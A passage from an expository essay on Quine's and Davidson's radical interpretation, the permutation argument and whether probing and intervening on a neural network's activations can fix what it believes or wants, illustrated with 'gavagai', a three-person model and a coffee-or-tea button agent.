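# Radical interpretation from the inside: do a network's activations settle what it wants?

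## What is radical interpretation, and what changes when the interpreter can look inside?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker, or any other system, believes, wants and means, without assuming any of the three at the start. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) named the task and based it on a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. O. Quine, about a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. Both men concluded that everything the linguist could observe would fit more than one account of what the speakers mean, though they disagreed about how much this matters.

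The linguist could watch, listen and ask questions. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, can also read every number a network computes and change any of them. Whether this access settles what the linguist could not depends on what was missing from the linguist's evidence.

### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist with a speaker whose language is completely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in situations she chooses, because the remarks people volunteer do not show what else they would have agreed to. To understand the answers, she needs the words for yes and no, which she also has to guess. Quine's speaker answers questions with "Evet" or "Yok". If the linguist repeats the speaker's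 remarks back to him and mostly gets "Evet", that word probably means yes.

She can now ask "Gavagai?" in new situations, and the speaker assents when another rabbit is in view and dissents when an owl is. Quine defined a sentence's stimulus meaning as the sensory stimulations that would prompt assent to it, together with those that would prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning.

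The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a second linguist, who suspects that the speakers think of the world as made of parts rather than whole objects. He therefore translates "gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". He expects to find evidence against this translation if it is wrong, but he never does, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. "Lo, a brief time-slice of a rabbit" and "Lo, another manifestation of rabbithood" fit the evidence just as well. These translations disagree about what "gavagai" refers to, and the speakers' assent or dissent doesn't favour one over another.

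Quine argued that pointing and asking questions can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to rabbit parts. If an interpreter points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one, a yes seems to show that the word refers to whole rabbits, since the ear and foot are different parts of one animal. But the question already assumes a translation of the local phrase for "is the same as". If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker can say yes while talking about rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to repair the argument for whole rabbits. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine, on the ground that a translator can always adjust some other part of the dictionary to fit the new answer. The dictionaries get stranger with each adjustment, but that doesn't put them in conflict with the evidence.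 Philosophers later found a general method for producing such rivals, called the permutation argument. It starts from a reading, which is a complete assignment of contents to a system's states or behaviour, and systematically swaps the contents without making the reading fit any worse.

Quine had a second argument, which he thought deeper and which does not depend on the rabbit example. Two scientific theories can agree on every possible observation and still differ about unobservable things. A linguist who has translated all of a speaker's observation sentences could therefore attribute either theory to him. The two resulting translations may differ in the truth of whole sentences, not only in the reference of single words. Robert Kirk objected that this argument either relies on the first one or fails to reach its conclusion, and it has had less influence on readers than the rabbit example.

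On Quine's view, translation is still possible in practice. The linguist will write "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier and because she assumes the speaker is roughly like her. Quine claimed that these are good reasons for choosing a translation, but not evidence that it is the uniquely correct one.

### Davidson adds belief, then desire

Davidson asked the investigator to state what sentences mean instead of producing a translation manual, which for him amounted to giving a theory of the conditions under which each sentence is true. A manual only pairs sentences that have the same meaning, so someone could in principle have a manual between two languages and understand neither.

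The interpreter begins with facts about which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Suppose she holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near her. This is not enough to conclude that the sentence means that it is raining because, as Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson*, a speaker holds a sentence true because of both what she takes it to mean and what she believes. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but knows neither and must find both from the same evidence.

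Davidson wanted "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). His method was the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should attribute largely true and reasonable attitudes. If the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings, he can infer what she believes about the weather from the weather itself, and then infer what her words mean from that belief. Davidson later divided the principle in two. Under correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are prompted by whatever would prompt his own in her place. Under coherence, he interprets her as rational as far as he can, so that her beliefs fit together and her actions make sense in light of them. Davidson thought that no one could be interpreted without these principles,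 and that they are therefore part of what it is to have beliefs at all.

Charity makes interpretation possible, but by Davidson's own account it does not always produce a single result. Suppose someone applies the word "blue" to emeralds and to most other things that everyone else calls green. An interpreter can decide that she sees emeralds as everyone does and uses "blue" to mean green, so her statement "That emerald is blue" is true. Or he can decide that she means blue by "blue" and has a false belief about emeralds, so the statement is false. Both readings fit what she says, because the change in meaning compensates for the change in belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world makes one reading right and the other wrong, as long as the interpreter sticks to his choice.

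Desire is a further unknown. Early in his career, Davidson argued that a desire (or some other favourable attitude) and a belief about how to satisfy it together explain an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a man who flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each has a proposition as its object, as when someone believes that the light is off or wants it to be on. Davidson later joined this account of action to his account of language. The interpreter's basic evidence was now which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and the interpreter had to work out meanings, beliefs and desires together from a large pattern of such preferences.

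### Missing evidence and missing facts

It is easy to run together two claims here, and much of the dispute turns on keeping them apart.

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them may still be true. For example, no record survives of how many coins a particular Roman baker had in his till on a particular morning. Any reasonable number fits the evidence, but there was a true number. Indeterminacy means that even all the facts fit several answers, so no single one is the true one. Hamlet's blood type is indeterminate because several answers fit everything in the play, Shakespeare did not settle it, and there is no Hamlet outside the play to investigate.

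Quine thought there was no fact about which of the two dictionaries for "gavagai" is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown only that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, Chomsky pointed out, and nobody infers from this that there is no truth about tables and trees. He saw no reason to treat linguistics differently from physics. Quine answered that even a complete theory of nature, with every physical fact fixed, would leave both dictionaries possible. His conclusion followed because he also held that the physical facts either fix the facts about a subject or leave it with none.

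Davidson was less troubled by the multiplicity. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without contradicting each other. The comparison works well when two readings differ only in notation. It seems less apt in the emerald case, where the speaker is mistaken on one reading but not on the other.

Quine's reply to Chomsky has a weakness that matters a great deal for machines. Quine said that the indeterminacy of translation would withstand "the whole truth about nature", which must include the truth about brains. But he checked the dictionaries only against facts about assent and dissent, because he held that there is nothing to linguistic meaning beyond what shows in observable behaviour. Someone who rejects that restriction can accept every step of his argument about the rabbit and still side with Chomsky.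 Behaviour would then underdetermine meaning, and the missing facts might be inside the speaker's head. David Lewis allowed his interpreter every physical fact about a person, and David Chalmers has since posed the same task for AI systems.

### What the interpreter of a network has

A neural network takes an input, such as a text or a picture, as a list of numbers and transforms the list in many steps to produce an output. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers that govern those steps, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each step, so they differ from input to input. An interpreter with full access has a complete and exact record of both, which no neuroscientist has for any human brain.

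She can also run the same network on the same input a thousand times, or change one word and run it again. The linguist's speaker remembers yesterday's questions and may be tired of them, but a network restored to its starting state carries nothing over from the last run, so its answers to a million variants of a question all come from the same subject in the same condition. This is still behavioural evidence, though in quantities that Quine's linguist could have gathered only in theory. The new kind of evidence comes from the network's activations, which researchers study with two basic tools.

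The first is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. To train one to predict whether a picture contains a rabbit, she runs the network on several thousand pictures, labels each one yes or no, and records the activations at one point in the calculation as a list of numbers *a*. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results, *w·a + b*, and a total above zero counts as a yes. Training finds coefficients *w* and a constant *b* that reproduce most of the labels. If the probe then does well on pictures it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about rabbits, though the network itself may not use it.

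To test whether the network uses what the probe found, the researcher intervenes by changing activations during a run and observing the effects downstream. She might overwrite them with activations recorded from another picture, or push them along the direction the probe found, replacing *a* with *a + αw* for some chosen strength *α*. If a network that was describing an empty field starts to describe a field with a rabbit in it, the altered activations play some part in producing the description. If the description doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The probe may have found a by-product that the network doesn't use, or the network may hold the same information in a second place that the researcher did not change.

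Such tools can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. For example, two programs might multiply whole numbers up to twelve, one by looking up a stored table and the other by repeated addition. They give the same answers, but anyone who can watch the intermediate numbers as they compute 4 × 7 will see 7, 14 and 21 only in the program that adds.

But if the rabbit probe's label is changed from "contains a rabbit" to "contains an undetached rabbit part", the positive and negative examples stay the same. Training therefore yields the same coefficients, and the intervention has the same effect. The second linguist could have run the same experiment and reported it as a discovery about rabbit parts.

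Some readings of a network fit its behaviour on every possible input. The question is whether adding its weights, its activations and the result of every possible intervention would exclude any of these readings, and whether it would exclude all but one. On another view, an internal finding bears on belief, desire or meaning only after someone has interpreted it, by the same methods and with the same charity as behaviour, so the same gap remains. The multiplication programs count in favour of the first view, that internal data narrow the readings, and the relabelled probe counts in favour of the second. Internal data could well remove a great many readings and still leave more than one.

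### Why wants are harder than beliefs

Beliefs are supposed to match the world, so an interpreter can use the world to help identify them. If some state of a system appears when rain starts and disappears when the rain stops, that state is a candidate for the belief that it is raining, and the interpreter can check by looking out of the window. Charity, the assumption that a speaker is mostly right about her surroundings, is useful only because the interpreter can see those surroundings too.

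An interpreter cannot work out a subject's desires by assuming that they are mostly true, as he can with beliefs, because desires are not true or false. A farmer who wishes for rain under a clear sky is not mistaken, and a clear sky is when one would expect him to wish for it. The interpreter can assume instead that the subject's desires are reasonable, or like his own, but this assumption is weaker, and it is more doubtful for a system very unlike a person.

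That leaves action, and an interpreter can infer a want from an action only by also assuming a belief. A woman presses a switch and the room goes dark. Perhaps she wanted darkness, or perhaps she wanted more light and pressed the wrong switch. If she does it every evening, a mistake becomes implausible, so charity about her beliefs does help. But even if all her beliefs are true, she may want to sleep, save electricity, or keep the neighbours from seeing in, and pressing the switch serves each of these. More observation would narrow the list, but only through further actions, each of which needs a belief and a want to explain it.

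A researcher who trains a probe for rain can take her labels from weather records. To train a probe that detects whether a network wants rain, she needs examples in which it does and examples in which it doesn't, and she can't use weather records to tell them apart. She has to label them based on what the network does, or what it outputs when asked about itself, so she has interpreted its behaviour before looking at any activations. A colleague who interpreted that behaviour differently could label the examples differently and train a different probe.

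## How can contents be swapped without any evidence noticing?

Quine's example uses rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, which are hard to tell apart because neither is ever present without the other. The permutation argument doesn't require the objects to occur together. It exchanges any objects for any others, however far apart they are, and changes the rest of the reading to compensate.

### Changing the names and the predicates together

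Davidson's example uses the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". On the ordinary theory of what the words mean, "Rome" refers to Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's rival theory, on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. On this theory the sentence is true if the area 100 miles south of Rome is 100 miles south of a city in Italy, which is the case exactly when Rome is a city in Italy. "Paris is a city in Italy" is false on both theories. An interpreter has to shift the name and the predicate by the same distance. If he shifted only the name, "Rome is a city in Italy" would be false, because the area 100 miles south of Rome is open sea.

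Quine's general method uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns each object one proxy, shared with no other object. The interpreter takes each name to refer to the proxy of its old referent, and each predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. In one of Quine's examples, a thing's proxy is its cosmic complement, the whole universe apart from that thing. "Fido" then refers to everything except Fido, "dog" applies to anything that is the universe minus a dog, and "Fido is a dog" is still true.

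The function can also leave almost everything where it was. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, swaps only a person called Billy and the Taj Mahal. "Billy" now refers to the Taj Mahal, and "is running" applies to the Taj Mahal whenever Billy is running, so "Billy is running" is true at the same times as before. Williams calls this extreme inscrutability. The rabbit example is moderate by comparison, because every translation of "gavagai" still has something to do with rabbits. If the permutation argument is sound, "London" no more refers to London than to Sydney or any other object.

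### A model with three people

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam stated the argument in terms of models. In logic, a model of a language consists of a set of objects and a record of what each name refers to and what each predicate applies to. Suppose the objects are three people, Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann is the tallest, Cal is the shortest, and only Ann smokes. The swap puts Ben in Ann's place, Cal in Ben's and Ann in Cal's.

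| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cal |
| "Cal" | Cal | Ann |
| "smokes" | Ann | Ben |
| "is taller than" | (Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cal), (Ann, Cal) | (Ben, Cal), (Cal, Ann), (Ben, Ann) |

"Ann smokes" is true on the swapped reading because "Ann" refers to Ben, and Ben is on the swapped list for "smokes". "Ben is taller than Ann" is false on both readings, since the ordinary list doesn't contain the pair (Ben, Ann) and the swapped list doesn't contain (Cal, Ben). Sentences without names agree too. "Someone who smokes is taller than everyone else" is true because of Ann on the ordinary reading and because of Ben on the swapped one. The truth of a sentence built with words like "not" and "and" depends only on the truth of the simpler sentences in it, so these words can't introduce a difference.

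Three objects can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the ordinary reading has five rival readings. With ten objects, it has 3,628,799.

The table covers only one situation. If Ann gave up smoking, "Ann smokes" would become false on the ordinary reading, but it would stay true on the swapped one if "smokes" still applied to Ben. The interpreter can prevent this by replacing the list with a rule that "smokes" applies to Ben in exactly the situations where Ann smokes. Putnam proved a general result of this kind in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). If, on a given interpretation of a language's predicates, at least one of them applies to some things and not to others in at least one possible situation, then a different interpretation makes the same sentences true in each possible situation.

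Putnam's example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". When a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, he lets "cat" apply to cherries and "mat" to trees. When a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual meanings. When no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and since no cherry is ever on a quark, the sentence is false, just as it is under the usual interpretation. A speaker could assent to the sentence all their life, whenever it is true, without showing which interpretation is correct.

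*Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) considers two ways an interpreter might reject the swapped theories just for being roundabout. One is to insist that a good theory lead directly to the result that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. A swapped theory leads instead to the longer result that the sentence is true if and only if Asa's proxy is the proxy of someone who runs. But the interpreter has to use the speakers' behaviour to decide which result to require. They hold "Asa runs" true whenever Asa runs, and equally whenever Asa's proxy is the proxy of a runner, so she needs a reason to start from one description rather than the other.

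She might instead prefer the simpler theory. Williams answers by inventing the name "Fasa" for Asa's proxy and the verb "fruns" for being the proxy of a runner. In the new vocabulary, "Asa" refers to Fasa and "runs" applies to whatever fruns, so the swapped theory is as short as the original. She can use simplicity to choose between them only if some vocabulary is the right one to measure it in. David Lewis tried to find one by proposing that certain properties are more natural than others.

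### Coffee, tea and two buttons

Minds raise the same difficulty as languages. On one familiar theory, a subject has whatever beliefs and desires make its actions sensible ways to achieve its ends. Chalmers points out in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that an interpreter who has found one such set of attitudes can easily permute their contents to produce other sets that make equally good sense of the actions.

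Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and always presses A. On the coffee reading, it values coffee at 10 and tea at 4. It believes that A gives coffee with probability 0.9 and tea with probability 0.1, and that B has the reverse odds. The expected value of a button is the value of each drink multiplied by its probability, added up:

- A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- B: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

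The tea reading swaps coffee and tea in both the agent's desires and its beliefs. The agent values tea at 10 and coffee at 4, and believes that A gives tea with probability 0.9. The sums are the same, so A is again worth 9.4 and B 4.6.

An interpreter who swapped the drinks in only the belief or only the desire would make the wrong prediction. A translator makes a similar mistake by reinterpreting "Rome" without also reinterpreting "is a city in Italy".

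| Drink it values at 10 | Drink it expects from A | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Predicted press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee | 9.4 | 4.6 | A |
| tea | tea | 9.4 | 4.6 | A |
| tea | coffee | 4.6 | 9.4 | B |
| coffee | tea | 4.6 | 9.4 | B |

If the agent presses the button with the higher expected value, its behaviour therefore rules out two of the four combinations. An interpreter who doubts its planning has even more readings to choose from. The behaviour doesn't rule out any single value or belief, since coffee and tea each appear in a row that predicts A.

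Buchanan and Dogramaci make the same point without a permutation in *Representation and Rationality*. They imagine Karl, who has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry and goes looking for another. He may expect it to be green and love green emeralds. Or he may be less sure, think it might be blue, and go looking partly because he loves blue ones too. They argue that these two Karls could share every disposition to act. Their more general argument is that whatever Karl does, including betting on the colour, an interpreter can find desires that make it rational on either belief.

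Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that an agent's choices leave its beliefs and desires radically open. Many people, according to Elliott, take theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage to show instead that choices can determine both, if they are orderly enough. But Chalmers writes that Ramsey assumed at the start that the interpreter already knows some of the agent's preferences between outcomes. An interpreter who knows that the agent prefers coffee to tea can reject the tea reading, but that preference is what she was trying to find out.

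### Opening the agent

Suppose the agent is a small network and the interpreter can read every number in it. She finds a 10 in a place she labels slot 1 and a 4 in a place she labels slot 2. For button A, the network stores 0.9 for slot 1 and 0.1 for slot 2, and for button B it stores the reverse. On each run, it multiplies each slot's number by the number stored for that slot, adds the results to get 9.4 for A and 4.6 for B, and activates the output for the button with the larger total.

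She has learned that something inside the network works like a value, which behaviour alone might never have shown her. A network with nothing like that inside, pressing A from fixed habit, would have behaved the same way until its circumstances changed. But neither slot is labelled with a drink. Slot 1 holds the value of coffee on one reading and the value of tea on the other, and all the numbers and the relations between them are the same on both readings.

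Intervening doesn't help either. If she lowers slot 1 from 10 to 2, the totals fall to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 for A and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8 for B, so the agent presses B. On the coffee reading, she has made coffee less attractive, so the agent has chosen the button more likely to give tea. The tea reading gives the same explanation with the drinks swapped. A supporter of either reading would have predicted the press, and could predict the effect of any other change she made to the numbers.

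The interpreter has not yet checked how the network responds to the drinks themselves. Suppose a sensor in the cup holder switches on one of two "outcome observed" states after each press, and the network sets its probabilities by counting how often each state follows each button. The first state updates the probabilities for slot 1, and the second updates those for slot 2. The first state switches on when the interpreter pours coffee into the cup, and the second when she pours tea. These connections between drinks and states are anchors, which limit how she can swap the contents. Anyone who still defends the tea reading must claim that the agent mistakes coffee for tea every time it gets a cup.

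The interpreter can also use what the buttons actually deliver. If A delivers coffee nine times in ten, the agent's probabilities are correct on the coffee reading and badly wrong on the tea reading. This is evidence for the coffee reading only if the agent's beliefs are likely to be roughly true, so the interpreter is relying on the principle of charity. She would learn nothing from the buttons if each delivered both drinks equally often.

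She can also make the difference show in the agent's behaviour by refilling the machine so that A delivers mostly tea and B mostly coffee. The agent presses A, gets tea several times, revises its probabilities and moves to B. An agent that wanted tea and could recognise it would have stayed with A. A defender of the tea reading can respond by swapping the drinks in the observed states as well, so that the agent mistakes the tea for coffee and moves to B to get away from it. This extended reading fits every press again, but only by attributing to the agent an error about the drinks that it will never correct, however many it drinks.

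### What the swap assumes

For language, Williams reduces the argument in *The price of inscrutability* to two premises. The first, which logicians can prove, is that many different assignments of reference to words give the right results for whole sentences. The second is the philosophical claim that a theory of meaning only has to get whole sentences right, which Williams finds in some form in Quine, Davidson, Putnam and Lewis. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) identifies a similar premise in Quine and Davidson, that only the use of language, understood as behaviour, determines reference.

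For an agent like the drinker, the argument needs four assumptions:

1. At least one reading fits the evidence to begin with.
2. The swap pairs contents one to one, so that it never runs two different contents together.
3. The interpreter can carry the swap through every state that has a content, including observations as well as beliefs and desires.
4. Only the agent's choices and the relations among its internal states count for or against a reading.

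An anchor doesn't affect the mathematics. The connection between coffee and the first "outcome observed" state is neither a choice nor a relation inside the network, so an interpreter who counts it as evidence drops the fourth assumption. If the connection also fixes what the observed state is about, she can't apply the swap to every state, and the third assumption fails too.

Davidson resisted this use of causes. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, explains what is at stake by imagining an exact duplicate of Earth in another universe, where everything happens just as it does here. An interpreter could take all of a speaker's words to be about the duplicates, and every sentence would keep its truth value. But if the speaker walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat and says so, this reading implies that she has suddenly formed a belief about a cat in the other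 universe. If the interpreter takes her perceptions to be about the duplicates too, nobody can explain how she saw that cat.

Davidson replied to such appeals that the interpreter can permute causal relations as well. Jackman answers that to make sense of people at all, we have to take them to be talking about the things that cause their perceptions, so causation isn't an addition to the theory that itself needs interpreting. Putnam's critics and defenders have argued at length over whether any such constraint is just more theory to reinterpret. Jackman's side seems stronger in the case of the drinker, because the interpreter who pours coffee and watches a state switch on isn't interpreting the word "cause" in the agent's language, and the agent may not have a language.

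Even so, an anchor can leave several candidates. If the sensor measures only temperature, and the machine always serves coffee hot and tea iced, then the first state might be about coffee, hot drinks, or a reading on the sensor. Philosophers disagree about how far along the causal chain to look. Quine matched sentences to stimulation at the senses, whereas Davidson, as Lepore and Ludwig explain, matched them to the distant events the speaker was responding to. Davidson's approach supports choosing the drink over the sensor reading, but the state could still be about either coffee or hot drinks. This is moderate indeterminacy, since every candidate has something to do with what is in the cup.

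An interpreter can also limit the swap to contents that no anchor fixes. In *Representational scepticism* (Williams 2016), Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that they fly up and he can catch them. On the obvious reading, he believes that he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. On the rival reading, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him and very differently beyond, and he wants to be rich in that kind of world. Both readings explain why he hits the seesaw. The two worlds match in everything Karl perceives and does, so the readings can agree on the contents of his perceptions and actions and still differ about what else he believes and wants. Williams found that the argument works only on some theories of rational choice, and that it fails on the one Lewis accepted.

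Chalmers thinks this problem has a fairly simple solution. If perception fixes the content of a concept such as being one metre apart, Karl can use the same concept to think about distances far beyond what he can see. He does this by adding up one metre after another, so his thoughts about distant places get their contents from his perception of near ones. This solution assumes that the concept in his thought inherits its content from the one in his perception, so the interpreter would have to know something about how the two are connected inside him.

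### Celsius, Fahrenheit and the wrong drink

Davidson accepted that the swaps were possible and thought them as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The formula F = 1.8 × C + 32 converts one scale into the other, and the only mistake is to switch scales halfway through. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes another of Davidson's examples, this one about desire. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how a person values three things relative to one another, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. Multiplying each number in the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second set.

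The same conversion turns the drinker's values of 10 and 4 into 118 and 28. The expected value of A becomes 0.9 × 118 + 0.1 × 28 = 109, and B's becomes 37. Converting the old totals of 9.4 and 4.6 directly gives the same results. Since the conversion never changes which of two totals is larger, no choice, however unusual, could be evidence for one set of numbers over the other. Davidson's comparison with temperature fits this case exactly.

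The disagreement over coffee and hot drinks is different because the two readings rank some drinks in opposite orders, so no formula converts one into the other. An agent that values coffee and an agent that values hot drinks will press the same buttons as long as the machine serves its coffee hot and its tea iced. If someone then offers a choice between iced coffee and hot tea, the first agent will take the coffee and the second will take the tea. The evidence so far underdetermines the answer, but the interpreter can get more by offering that choice, or by inspecting the network to see whether it stores one value for hot drinks or separate values for hot tea and hot coffee.

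The full exchange of coffee and tea, with the observed states included, is harder to classify. Like a change of temperature scale, it leaves predictions unchanged, and it leaves practical advice unchanged too. On the exchanged reading, the agent prefers tea but takes coffee to be tea, so someone who wanted to please it would still serve coffee. But while "20 degrees Celsius" and "68 degrees Fahrenheit" can both be true of one room, "it wants coffee more than tea" and "it wants tea more than coffee" can't both be true of the agent unless some of the words have changed their meaning.

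In the case of reference, Davidson said that the words do change. The word "gift" applies to poison in Scandinavian languages and to presents in English, and nobody sees a contradiction. Similarly, he suggested that "English" names a cluster of languages, one for each way of assigning objects to words, and that theories which seem to conflict are therefore about different languages. In *Davidson on reference*, Williams asks what could make a name refer to a person in one of these languages and to her proxy in another, when every fact about the speakers is the same for both.

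Williams also argues, in *The price of inscrutability*, that accepting the swaps would undermine ordinary reasoning. He extends the permutation argument so that a word's reference can change from one moment to the next while the predicates change to match. If no fact rules this out, nothing guarantees that "London" refers to the same thing in an argument's premise as in its conclusion, and a thinker can no longer trust an inference just because its form is valid. The drinker could have the same problem, since a reading on which coffee and tea change places every day at noon would fit all its presses, but a belief it stored about coffee in the morning would be about tea by the afternoon.

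## Did the philosophers think that facts about the brain would help?

Quine, Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett all considered what an interpreter could learn from a subject's brain, but none of them expected it to single out one reading. David Lewis, who gave his interpreter every physical fact about the subject, was much more hopeful. Their reasons matter for networks because an argument that no physical fact could help applies to activations as much as to neurons, while an argument about what someone can observe from outside doesn't apply to activations.

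### Quine and the whole truth about nature

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, warned against thinking of a speaker's mind as a black box whose contents would settle the translation. "The problem is not one of hidden facts", he wrote, of the sort that brain physiology might uncover. He was willing to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction that people can draw in ordinary talk about minds. On his view, if "he believes A" and "he believes B" are only two ways of describing the same man, nothing in his brain corresponds to the difference.

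Quine still had to show that the two descriptions don't reflect a real difference. He used his second argument, applied here to a foreign physicist and two theories, A and B, that contradict each other but fit every possible observation. Quine argued that if a linguist can attribute either theory to the physicist with only moderately roundabout translations, she has no basis for choosing between them. New data won't help her, because both theories will fit it. Questioning the physicist won't help either, because she can interpret his answers under either translation scheme.

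An old example comes from Newton's mechanics, in which no experiment can detect whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity. According to theory A, it is at rest. According to theory B, it moves at five kilometres a second in a particular direction. The foreign physicist has a word for a quantity, and he writes that its value for the solar system is zero. If we translate the word as "velocity", he believes A, but if we translate it as "velocity minus five kilometres a second in that direction", he believes B, because the value is then zero only if the solar system is moving as B describes.

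If the linguist opens the speaker's head and finds the state that carries the zero through his calculations, it will be the same state on both translations, just as slot 1 of the coffee drinker held the same 10 on both readings. So this internal fact doesn't help her, and Quine claimed that no physical fact would. His 1968 reply to Chomsky stated the claim in terms of all the truths of nature. He made it more exact in *Things and Their Place in Theories* (1981), which Moser and Trout reprinted in *Contemporary Materialism* (1995). There he wrote that two rival translation manuals are compatible with all the same distributions of states and relations over elementary particles. He added that nobody needs to be able to find out what those distributions are. The facts he held constant therefore include the state of every neuron and every activation in a network.

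Friedman (1975), in *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation*, asked whether Quine had justified a claim this strong. He called the claim of underdetermination the epistemological version of Quine's thesis, and the claim of indeterminacy the ontological version. The ontological version needs some limit on what counts as a fact, since otherwise anyone could count the correct translation as one. Quine counted only what the physical facts determine. Temperature qualifies because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who knows the average kinetic energy of a body's molecules knows all there is to know about its temperature.

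The two versions can come apart. If Quine is right about scientific theories in general, the evidence doesn't select a single chemical theory, and yet the physical facts determine the chemical ones. A complete proof that evidence can't settle translation would therefore leave open that translation is like chemistry. Friedman described two ways in which a higher-level theory could depend on physics:

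- In strong reduction, each predicate of the theory applies to exactly the same things as some single predicate of physics, as "water" does if water is H₂O.
- In weak reduction, each predicate corresponds to a set of physical conditions, perhaps an infinite one, and any member of the set is enough. Many philosophers think of pain like this. No one physical state is present in every creature in pain, but each case of pain is some physical state playing the same role.

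To show that translation is worse off than chemistry, Quine would have to show that "means rabbit" has neither kind of physical counterpart. Friedman observed that most of Quine's discussion in *Word and Object* is about evidence and method, and concluded that Quine had given no reason to think linguistics differs from chemistry or biology in this respect.

His criticism seems right about the 1970 argument, in which Quine holds only the observation sentences constant and never checks a translation against facts about the brain. Quine saw no gap there because he had already restricted the facts about meaning to observable behaviour, which made the brain irrelevant. Someone who rejects that restriction still has to check whether particular internal facts distinguish the two translations. The physicist's zero and the drinker's slots don't, but that doesn't prove that no internal fact would.

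### Art, Tom and the body run from Mars

Davidson (1973) argued in *The Material Mind* that complete physical knowledge of a person would give no shortcut to knowing what that person believes, wants and means. He imagined scientists who understand the human body so well that they build an artificial man, Art, out of the same materials as a natural one. Art moves and makes sounds as people do, and his builders can explain each movement physically. They could take Art apart instead of running experiments on him, and work out what he would do in any circumstances they specified. But they would then have a long list of things Art does or would do, and they would still have to interpret it as they would anyone else's behaviour.

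Davidson held that the mental supervenes on the physical, which means that two beings alike in every physical respect can't differ mentally. But he denied that any strict law connects kinds of brain state with kinds of belief. An interpreter attributes a belief partly because it makes sense alongside the subject's other attitudes, and physicists don't identify physical states in that way. Suppose Art's builders have found a state S that has always been present when he believed it would rain. One morning S is present, but Art leaves his umbrella at home, hangs out his washing and says it will stay dry. The builders would probably stop calling S the belief that it will rain. They would be relying on his behaviour, which they had hoped to bypass by looking at S.

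The example depends on how much else the builders know. If S had a clear place in a well-tested account of how Art reasons, they might instead conclude that he was lying or distracted. Davidson's argument is more convincing against an isolated correlation than against a large body of internal findings that support one another.

Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson, agreed that psychology doesn't reduce to physics but thought Davidson had drawn the contrast badly. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) pointed out that physicists also study systems that are open to outside influence, don't behave deterministically, and can't be understood piece by piece. He also complained that Davidson proved nothing in detail. Davidson liked to compare the gap between mind and physics to the impossibility of defining truth for a language within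 that language, but he had no exact theory like the one behind that result in logic.

Suppes also claimed that psychology has statistical laws as serious as those of physics. In one of his models, a child learning a concept is either in an unlearned state or in a learned one. On each trial she moves from the unlearned state to the learned one with probability *c*, and she never moves back. She always answers correctly once she has learned, and before that she guesses correctly with probability *p*. The chance that she is still unlearned on trial *n* is (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹, and she then errs with probability 1 − *p*, so her chance of a correct answer is

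1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.25, this gives 0.5 on the first trial, 0.625 on the second and about 0.72 on the third. Suppes applied the model to children who were learning elementary mathematical ideas from displays that never repeated, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. Nobody observes the moment of learning, so the experimenter infers it from the pattern of answers, much as a physicist infers the probability that an atom will decay.

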